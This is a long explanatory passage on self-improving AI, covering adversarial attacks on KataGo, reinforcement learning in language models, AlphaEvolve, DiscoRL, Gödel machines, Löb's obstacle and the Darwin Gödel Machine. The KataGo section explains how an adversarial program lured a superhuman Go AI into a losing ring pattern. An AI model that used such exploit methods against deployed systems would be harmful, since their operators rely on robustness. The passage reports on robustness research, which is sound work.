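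Sutton did allow for some human design. He wanted people to build in only the methods a system uses to make discoveries, and he accepted that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions. Much of his disagreement with Brooks is therefore about how much the remaining human work matters, which depends on the claim. Brooks's list of that work is a serious objection to the claim that AI can develop without people. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a system can surpass its designers at its task, since AlphaZero found strategies that DeepMind's researchers did not know. People also wrote AlphaZero's learning rule, although other researchers have tried to make machines discover such rules.

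Brooks's point about chips concerns the speed of progress. If each chip improves more slowly, developers can still increase computation by buying more chips, but they must pay for improvement that Sutton expected to come almost free.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a serious weakness in programs of this kind in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They targeted KataGo, a free Go program that had learned mainly through self-play like AlphaZero's. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was running at settings that normally make it superhuman.

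Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without computer help. It also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played.

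The likely explanation is that self-play teaches a program about the positions that it and its copies reach. If neither side ever tries the ring, the program never loses a game because of the mistake. KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all of them.

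A program such as KataGo can be far stronger than any person in ordinary play and still make errors that a moderate player would avoid. Match results are therefore limited evidence of how a system will perform, especially in situations unlike its training. But these errors are a weak argument against learning, because another learning program found a flaw that KataGo's designers and years of human opponents had missed.

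### From imitation to experience

A program learning Go can practice in a perfect simulator, and every game has an undisputed winner. Most work that people care about has no perfect simulator and no such clear measure of success, so researchers turned to human data and trained language models to predict enormous amounts of text. These models could do a far wider range of tasks than AlphaZero, but they learned to do them largely by imitating human writing.

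Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would stop improving if it only imitated people. Imitation can make a model competent at what people already do, but a new theorem or drug is by definition missing from the human record. Developers have also used up, or soon will use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. Further progress needs data that gets better as the system does. An agent's own experience gets better in this way because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would, as AlphaGo Zero did with each round of self-play.

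The source of the reward also matters. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because people rate a proposal before anyone has seen what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a plan that is better than the raters realise. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. People can still supply these rewards if they judge results, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of rating the recipe on paper.

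Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by attempting proofs and using the checker to find out which were correct. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience, but it also shows that human data can be a useful starting point.

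The claim that imitation stops near human level is less certain than the claim that experience can go beyond it. An imitator can combine the knowledge of thousands of specialists and may find connections they had all missed. Silver and Sutton also assert that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" without giving measurements. Another difficulty is that a grounded reward can still be the wrong one. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a system combine many signals, such as heart rate and sleep for a user who wants to get fitter, and adjust the combination when the user is unhappy with the outcome. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the agent will pursue what people want.

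### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

If this argument is right, reinforcement learning should enable a language model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each one many attempts at problems with checkable answers.

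Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *q* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Suppose the original model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each, its average success rate rises from 1.5% to 30%, which looks like a large new ability. With 256 attempts at each, the original model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will almost certainly solve A but will never solve B. Training has made the model much more reliable at a problem it could already solve, and the model has lost its ability to solve the other.

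In tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many. The original models could already produce most of the trained models' correct reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve. These results are some evidence against the expectation that learning from experience will go further than imitation.

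Other researchers questioned the measure, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts.

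Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least for a small model on some tasks.

Whether training sharpens an ability or adds one also depends on how many attempts the test allows. AlphaGo Zero's first network, which had random weights, could in principle have produced any winning game by luck, given enough attempts, but nobody would conclude that it could already play Go. If a correct solution has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, making it likely is in practice a new ability, whereas if the chance is one in fifty, the gain is closer to saving time. Yue and colleagues showed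 that much of the reinforcement learning they examined saved time in this way, but Liu's result makes it hard to treat this as a limit on the method.

### Open mathematical problems

Unsolved problems test more directly whether AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, because their answers can't be in the training data. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to his 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Announcements like this one leave out how many other problems the model attempted and what the attempts cost.

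The research organisation Epoch AI tried to supply those figures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

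In the results of 1 September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds, which do not count towards its score. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved five problems. It made between two and five unsuccessful attempts at most of the others.

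One of the five concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18, how small the largest member could be. He conjectured that it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. The best previous construction had brought it down to about 0.22. The solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the benchmark score.

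A proof that passes Lean's checker is almost certainly correct, but the checker can't measure how original it is. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. The model had also learned from human mathematics, so the results can't establish how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning. They still show that a system trained partly on human work can do more than repeat it.

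The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model may find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean. The proof of OpenAI's unit distance result was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

The count rose quickly after September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not a score for one model. It also doesn't measure the ability to find good problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider the harder part of much mathematical research. Erdős and other mathematicians posed all of these problems, and Bloom chose which ones the models would attempt.

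## Can AI systems design better learning algorithms than people do?

AlphaZero learned its own strategies, but people designed its network, wrote its learning algorithm and chose the games it played. Sutton argued that learned solutions tend to overtake hand-designed ones. If he is right, learned methods should eventually overtake hand-designed ones in AI research too.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, made this argument in detail in *AI-GAs* (2019). He called the usual way of building AI the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent one building block at a time and somebody must eventually combine them all into a working mind. His incomplete list had more than 50 blocks. If each came in only two versions, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, and a version that works well with some blocks may fail with others.

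His alternative was an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It rests on three "pillars":

- **Architectures.** An algorithm searches for the layout of the neural network, meaning its layers and the connections between them.
- **Learning algorithms.** An algorithm discovers how experience should change the network. This is meta-learning.
- **Environments.** An algorithm generates the tasks that the system trains on, in a useful order.

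Like Sutton, Clune relied mainly on the history of fields such as computer vision, where learned features had replaced hand-made ones. He also pointed to evolution, a simple process that produced human minds. Evolution proves that such an algorithm can exist, but it took billions of years and ran across a whole planet, so it is weak evidence that people have enough resources to run one.

Clune considered the third pillar, generating learning environments, the hardest. Self-play produces ever stronger opponents, but only inside a fixed world, so a program that only plays Go against itself won't learn to drive. It is also unclear how to score a generated environment. Clune borrowed an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test couldn't guide the breeding.

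Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely to reach general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty" about this and expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term.

### Neural architecture search and the random baseline

When Clune wrote, the first pillar looked the most advanced. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for others. Each proposed network trained on a set of small images, and its accuracy was the reward for the network that proposed it. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 processors at a time, and its best design slightly outperformed comparable networks designed by people. By 2019, a network designed by architecture search held the record on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark.

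Few of these searches had been compared with choosing designs at random. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar made that comparison in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), sampling at random from the same set of possible networks. Random search did about as well as leading methods on a language benchmark and came close on an image benchmark. A year later, Antoine Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on five image datasets in *NAS Evaluation is Frustratingly Hard*. Many of the methods did barely better than the average randomly chosen network, and training details often mattered more than architecture.

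This is probably because people had already done most of the design when they decided which networks the search could consider. Suppose they choose the options so well that every possible network scores between 96% and 97%, with all scores in that range equally likely. The best of ten random picks will score about 96.9% on average, so a better search could add only about 0.1 percentage points. The winning network may still beat every earlier one, but most of the credit belongs to the people who defined the options.

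Architecture search remained useful for narrower jobs, such as fitting image-recognition networks onto phones. But most large language models use variants of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers designed by hand in 2017. The record Clune cited was real, but weaker evidence for machine design than it appeared.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

Evidence for the second pillar has improved since 2019. A reinforcement-learning rule tells an agent how to change after an experience. Many hand-designed rules work as Samuel's checkers program did, by moving an earlier prediction towards a better-informed one. The agent predicts how much reward it will eventually collect, and the target is:

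target = reward just received + *γ* × predicted future reward from the next situation

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose an agent predicted 7, received a reward of 1 and now predicts 10 from the next situation. With *γ* = 0.9 the target is 10, so the agent should raise its estimate. People invented both the prediction and the formula. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, still described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

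Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented DiscoRL in *disco rl*. DiscoRL replaces the formula with a neural network called the *meta-network*, which receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for the agent's choice of actions and for its predictions. For some of these predictions, the agent outputs a list of numbers with no preset meaning, and the discovery process determines what they represent.

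Discovery uses two loops. In the inner loop, an agent with weights *θ* plays a game and moves its outputs towards the targets:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *α* ∇*D*(agent's outputs, targets)

*D* measures how far the outputs are from the targets, ∇*D* is the change in *θ* that would increase this distance fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. The outer loop changes *η*, the weights of the meta-network, to increase the reward *J* that the updated agent earns:

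*η*′ = *η* + *β* ∇*J*(*θ*′)

Here ∇*J* measures how a small change in *η* would have affected the agent's reward by changing the targets and, through them, the agent. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents, each in its own game, share the meta-network and contribute to its improvement. After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

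The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari video games. To test whether the rule was general, the researchers also used it to train agents on games that weren't used to discover it. According to their article in *Nature*, it beat the published results of hand-designed rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Those rules included MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. Disco57 also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without game-specific knowledge.

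A second version, Disco103, was trained on ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks as well as the original games, and it did better than the first version on games that neither had been trained on. This supports Clune's expectation that discovery benefits from more varied environments. Although the predictions had no preset meaning, some had come to indicate that large rewards were ahead, and others how uncertain the agent would soon be about its actions.

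These results are good evidence that a machine can discover a learning rule that competes with the best hand-designed ones and works outside its training games. But the researchers still chose the games, the form of the meta-network and the reward, and they used a conventional hand-designed method to estimate how the meta-network should change. There is also little evidence about which method of discovery works best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a "severe lack of comparison" between methods.

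### A smaller test, and games made by machine

Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, has since tested Disco103 under very different conditions. *GREMLIN* compared it on six games with DQN, a hand-designed rule that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. Disco103 had the higher average score in Qbert and Seaquest, and DQN had the higher average in the other four. Gaspard trained only five agents per game with each rule, and their scores varied so much that Disco103's lead in Seaquest, 441 to 389, could easily be luck.

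The test conditions were also far from those for which DeepMind had developed the rule. Gaspard's agents were small networks that made four million decisions per game, and in the Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen, so the test is weak evidence about Disco103 at full scale. But it suggests that a discovered rule may lose its advantage when the agents and their training change, which matters if other researchers are to use it instead of their own rules.

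Gaspard's main experiment was about Clune's third pillar. He generated games with random neural networks instead of using games made by people. One network determined how each action changed the state of the game. Another scored the new state, and a third picked a "correct" action for each state and penalised the agent for choosing anything else. Gaspard ran DeepMind's discovery method on 16 of these games.

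Agents trained with the resulting rule performed better than those trained with the untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study, including the six made by people. But the rule's results were below DQN's on each of those six. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained with the rule came close to DQN's average of 297 points, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

A learning rule can therefore learn something from machine-generated games that carries over to human games, but in this experiment it didn't learn enough. Gaspard couldn't tell whether the games were too similar or the training was too short. His rule trained on about 225 million steps of play, while Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion, and training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. People also still chose the environments indirectly, because Gaspard designed the family of games and kept only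 those on which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of actions.

### AlphaEvolve

DiscoRL stores its discovery in the weights of a network, which people find hard to read. A search can also work on ordinary program code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs through a kind of artificial evolution:

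1. **Set up.** A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The first version of the program can be very crude.
2. **Select.** The system picks a program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. **Mutate.** A language model proposes an edit. The original system used a fast version of Google's Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger version to produce occasional better ones.
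4. **Score.** The system runs the new program, usually on easy tests first so that it can discard bad candidates cheaply.
5. **Store.** The program goes into the database with its score. The database favours good programs but also preserves different kinds of program, because a mediocre one may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

Ashby's chess player would have used a random source to propose changes, most of them bad. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its proposals are much more likely to work. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals and its results improve with better models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and gained nothing from larger models.

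AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method both on the grid and within the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for matrices of complex numbers.

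The saving grows when a program splits a large matrix into blocks and uses the method at every level. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels, so the number of multiplications falls by about 10%, from 49⁵ to 48⁵. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but those methods don't work recursively on larger ones.

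AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by writing the method directly. It started from a standard optimization routine. Among other changes, it added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed numbers towards whole or half values. The resulting programs beat the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix. They can't learn from experience as an agent does, but they are better search algorithms than the ones people had used for this problem.

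AlphaEvolve can also develop learning algorithms. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used it to evolve new methods for games in which players have hidden information, and one of the new methods outperformed the best existing ones.

### A loop with small gains

AlphaEvolve also improved the systems on which it runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these savings:

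| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average |
| A *kernel*, or low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A kernel for the attention step in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |

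The second of these creates a feedback loop, because Gemini proposes the edits in AlphaEvolve, AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, and a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve more effective. This saving came from a better way of dividing large multiplications into pieces, not from the matrix result that attracted so much attention.

The loop is slow partly because speeding up one part of training can't save more time than that part takes. A kernel that runs 23% faster but cuts total training time by only 1% must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to find further savings elsewhere. If every new model cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 models. Each turn of the loop also has to wait for Google to train and adopt another model.

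AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time lets Google train the same model for slightly less, or a slightly larger model for the same money, but it doesn't make Gemini 1% better at proposing edits. The reported figures show that AI can contribute to its own development, but not that one round of improvement made the next one larger. AlphaEvolve also shortened some kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which may matter more for the pace of research than the 1% saving.

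Other researchers have shown that the general approach works without Google's system. *CodeEvolve (2025)* describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

How the work is divided between people and AI is harder to measure, because people do much of it before a search begins. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale (2025)* notes that the user typically provides the scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it towards valid solutions. Even a search that runs for days without human help may therefore depend on people having spent months working out what it should look for.

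### Autoresearch

The same idea can be tried on a smaller scale with one computer, without access to Google's data centres. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a short program that lets a coding agent experiment with how a small language model is trained. The agent edits a single file of training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent keeps the change if the predictions improve, discards it otherwise, and tries again.

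Karpathy ran an agent this way for about two days on nanochat, his code for training small chatbots. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The main risk in such an experiment is that, after 700 attempts, some changes will look good by luck or help only the model the agent tested them on. Karpathy partly addressed this by applying the changes to a model with twice as many layers, where they still worked. The changes also improved code he had already tuned by hand.

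Many of the changes corrected settings or oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention step. This is real research, but it is closer to careful tuning than to inventing a new way to learn. The run also doesn't show how many of these gains an ordinary automatic search over the same settings would have found. Early work on architecture search lacked the same comparison.

### Learned optimizers

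An *optimizer* is a routine that adjusts numbers to improve a score. When developers train a neural network, the optimizer sets how much each weight changes at each step, usually with a short formula that people devised. A *learned optimizer* replaces some or all of that formula with another trained neural network.

The largest attempt was VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google presented in 2022. They spent about 4,000 processor-months training it on a wide range of tasks so that others could use it without adjusting any settings. A year later, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They found that users still had to adjust a setting to suit the problem. They also found that VeLO did not train networks faster than its competitors or reliably find better solutions.

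Searching for a formula has had more success. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google searched through possible optimizer programs and simplified the best one by hand. The result, Lion, can be written in a few lines and uses less memory than Adam, the most common hand-designed optimizer.

Coding agents now also try to design learned optimizers. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, worked on a different kind of optimization, in which a program looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by testing a limited number of points. A neural network learns to guide the search. One agent edits the code of the whole optimizer, including the network and its training, while another edits the instructions that both agents follow.

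After 100 rounds of edits, the agents had turned a simple starting program into optimizers that outperformed the best human-made ones on three kinds of problem. However, Yu and colleagues appear to have used the same test problems to score candidates during the search and to make the final comparison, so some of the reported advantage may come from fitting those problems. The test problems were also all artificial functions, so the results can't show that the method would help to train a language model.

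### The choices left to people

In each of these experiments, people decided what the search could change, how to score the result and how much computation to spend.

| System | What the search could change | Score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's architecture search | Layers and connections of an image network | Accuracy on images kept out of training | 12,800 networks |
| DiscoRL | Weights of the meta-network | Reward in games that people chose | 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours (Disco103) |
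| AlphaEvolve | Code that the user marked | Function that the user wrote | Thousands of proposals, with up to about 100 hours of computing for each |
| Autoresearch | One file of training code | Prediction of unseen text | Five minutes of training per change |
| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | Code of the optimizer and the agents' instructions | Progress towards a known best answer | 100 rounds of edits |

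Automated searches can now choose from a wider range of designs. Zoph and Le's search could only select from a menu of network parts, whereas a coding agent can write any code that fits in the file. This makes it less likely that people have already done most of the design by choosing the options, although the search still gets a great deal of help from the starting program and from what the language model learned from human code.

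The length of each trial can determine which discoveries a search keeps. In Acrobot, a task in which an agent must swing a jointed arm above a line, agents trained with Gaspard's rule almost always failed after 500,000 steps. After four million, four of the five had learned to do it. A search that tested each rule for only 500,000 steps would have rejected this one. Autoresearch's five-minute trials have the same problem, because a change that slows learning at first may be better over a month of training. Longer trials would catch such changes, but the search could then run fewer of them.

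## Can an agent rewrite its own code and keep getting better?

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch could edit only the code that people had marked for them, and the code that ran the search stayed the same. An agent that can edit its own program could also improve the part that makes the improvements. But it could break that part too, so it needs a way to decide which edits to keep. One proposal is for the agent to prove that an edit will help before making it. The systems that researchers have built mostly try the edit and see whether it helps.

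### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine's code similarly contains a description of itself, so the machine can prove things about its own behaviour.

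It starts with four parts:

- **A problem solver.** This can be any program that attempts the task, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It doesn't have to be good.
- **A utility function, *u*.** This is usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent computing counts as a cost.
- **Axioms.** These are formal statements about the hardware, the starting code, the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
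- **A proof searcher.** This routine generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them.

The proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep running the current program)

When the machine finds one, it switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The new program may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old utility function.

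Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". Suppose the machine has found a rewrite that makes it 10% faster, and another hour of searching would find one that makes it 50% faster. If adopting the first would prevent it from finding the second, it should wait. The inequality accounts for this because "keep running the current program" includes continuing to search, so the machine can prove that switching is better only if switching beats everything it would gain by waiting.

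This kind of optimality is relative to the utility function, axioms and proof searcher that the designer supplied, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. The axioms also need to be true, because if one misdescribes the environment, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is a good idea.

A program that is better by this standard is not necessarily more intelligent. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. In another, the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

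### Why nobody has built a full version

Finding the proofs would take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs and gives shorter programs more of the running time. For any given program, the search takes longer than running that program alone by at most a constant factor. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. Suppose the programs use ten instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. It gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the running time, so if it needs a thousand steps, the whole search needs about 10²³. At a trillion steps a second, that would take a computer more than 3,000 years. The machine could in principle speed up its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the change was worthwhile.

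The axioms are also hard to write. Schmidhuber points out that they can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need to know exactly how the world will respond, but somebody still has to supply the right probabilities. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let a machine derive that a new prompt will make a language model better at fixing software bugs, so developers find out by trying the prompt.

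Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of this kind, if strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber says this shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either. This reply seems too quick, since engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but could never prove to be improvements.

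### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the new program would also rely on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic. For any statement *P*, Löb showed:

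If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

A consistent system *T* can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. To see why, let *P* be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system can't do.

Now suppose an agent designs bridges, and it approves a design only when it can prove in *T* that the bridge is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule:

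1. The agent can't check every bridge that the successor will design. If it could, it would hardly need the successor.
2. It therefore needs a general argument that the successor's bridges will be safe.
3. The obvious argument is that the successor will approve a bridge only if *T* proves it safe, and that any bridge *T* proves safe is safe.
4. The second half of this argument is a claim that *T*'s own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this claim about a particular bridge only if it can already prove that the bridge is safe.
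5. The agent therefore can't approve the successor, even though it would accept each of the successor's proofs if it had found the proof itself.

The obstacle suggests that the machine may seldom find a proof for the most interesting rewrites. It doesn't refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has found one. Some rewrites may still be easy to approve, such as Schmidhuber's example of a routine that does the same job in half the time. The machine only needs to show that switching is better than not switching, without calculating the value of either. Approving a successor that will make decisions the machine can't foresee is much harder.

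An agent can get around this obstacle if each successor uses a weaker system of proof. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so if the systems are numbered by strength, an agent using system 100 could approve a successor using system 99, and so on. But the agent can prove less after each rewrite, and after 100 rewrites it has no weaker system left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed agents that can approve similar successors without this decline, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

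Letting an agent trust its successors too freely causes a different problem. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe the *procrastination paradox*. An agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each day, it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Its successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

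Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. It learns to trust the estimates it will later make with more information, and it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The algorithm is theoretical and would need far too much computation to be useful.

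People manage without any of these methods. An engineer can't prove that her own reasoning is sound, but she can hire a colleague who reasons as she does if the bridges he designed have stayed up. An agent can judge a successor by its results in the same way. This doesn't give the guarantee that a proof would, but the agent no longer has to prove its own reliability.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

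Programs that modified themselves by trial and error existed long before language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the *success-story algorithm*, which undoes a program's changes to itself unless the program has earned reward faster since making them. Early systems like these had to search through vast numbers of low-level changes. Language models narrow the search, as in AlphaEvolve.

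Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, used this advantage in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests:

1. **Start.** The archive contains a single coding agent, which is a language model with a simple scaffold.
2. **Select a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
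3. **Diagnose.** A fixed routine uses a language model to examine the parent's code and its failures, then writes an instruction for one improvement.
4. **Self-edit.** The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
5. **Test.** The new agent attempts a few coding tasks, then more of them if it does well.
6. **Keep.** The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

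Like AlphaEvolve's database, the archive keeps weaker versions because they may become useful later. For example, a new search tool could slow an agent down but help a descendant that learns when to use it.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, the DGM's best agent solved 50% of the test tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

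The researchers made two comparison runs to find out which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents could not help produce further ones. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both runs produced worse agents than the full DGM, which is evidence that the agents were becoming better at editing agents as well as at fixing bugs. This is plausible because editing an agent is a coding task.

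A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mainly because every new agent had to attempt many tasks. The cost limited how often the researchers could repeat the experiment, and a few runs of a random process are weak evidence of how large the typical gain is.

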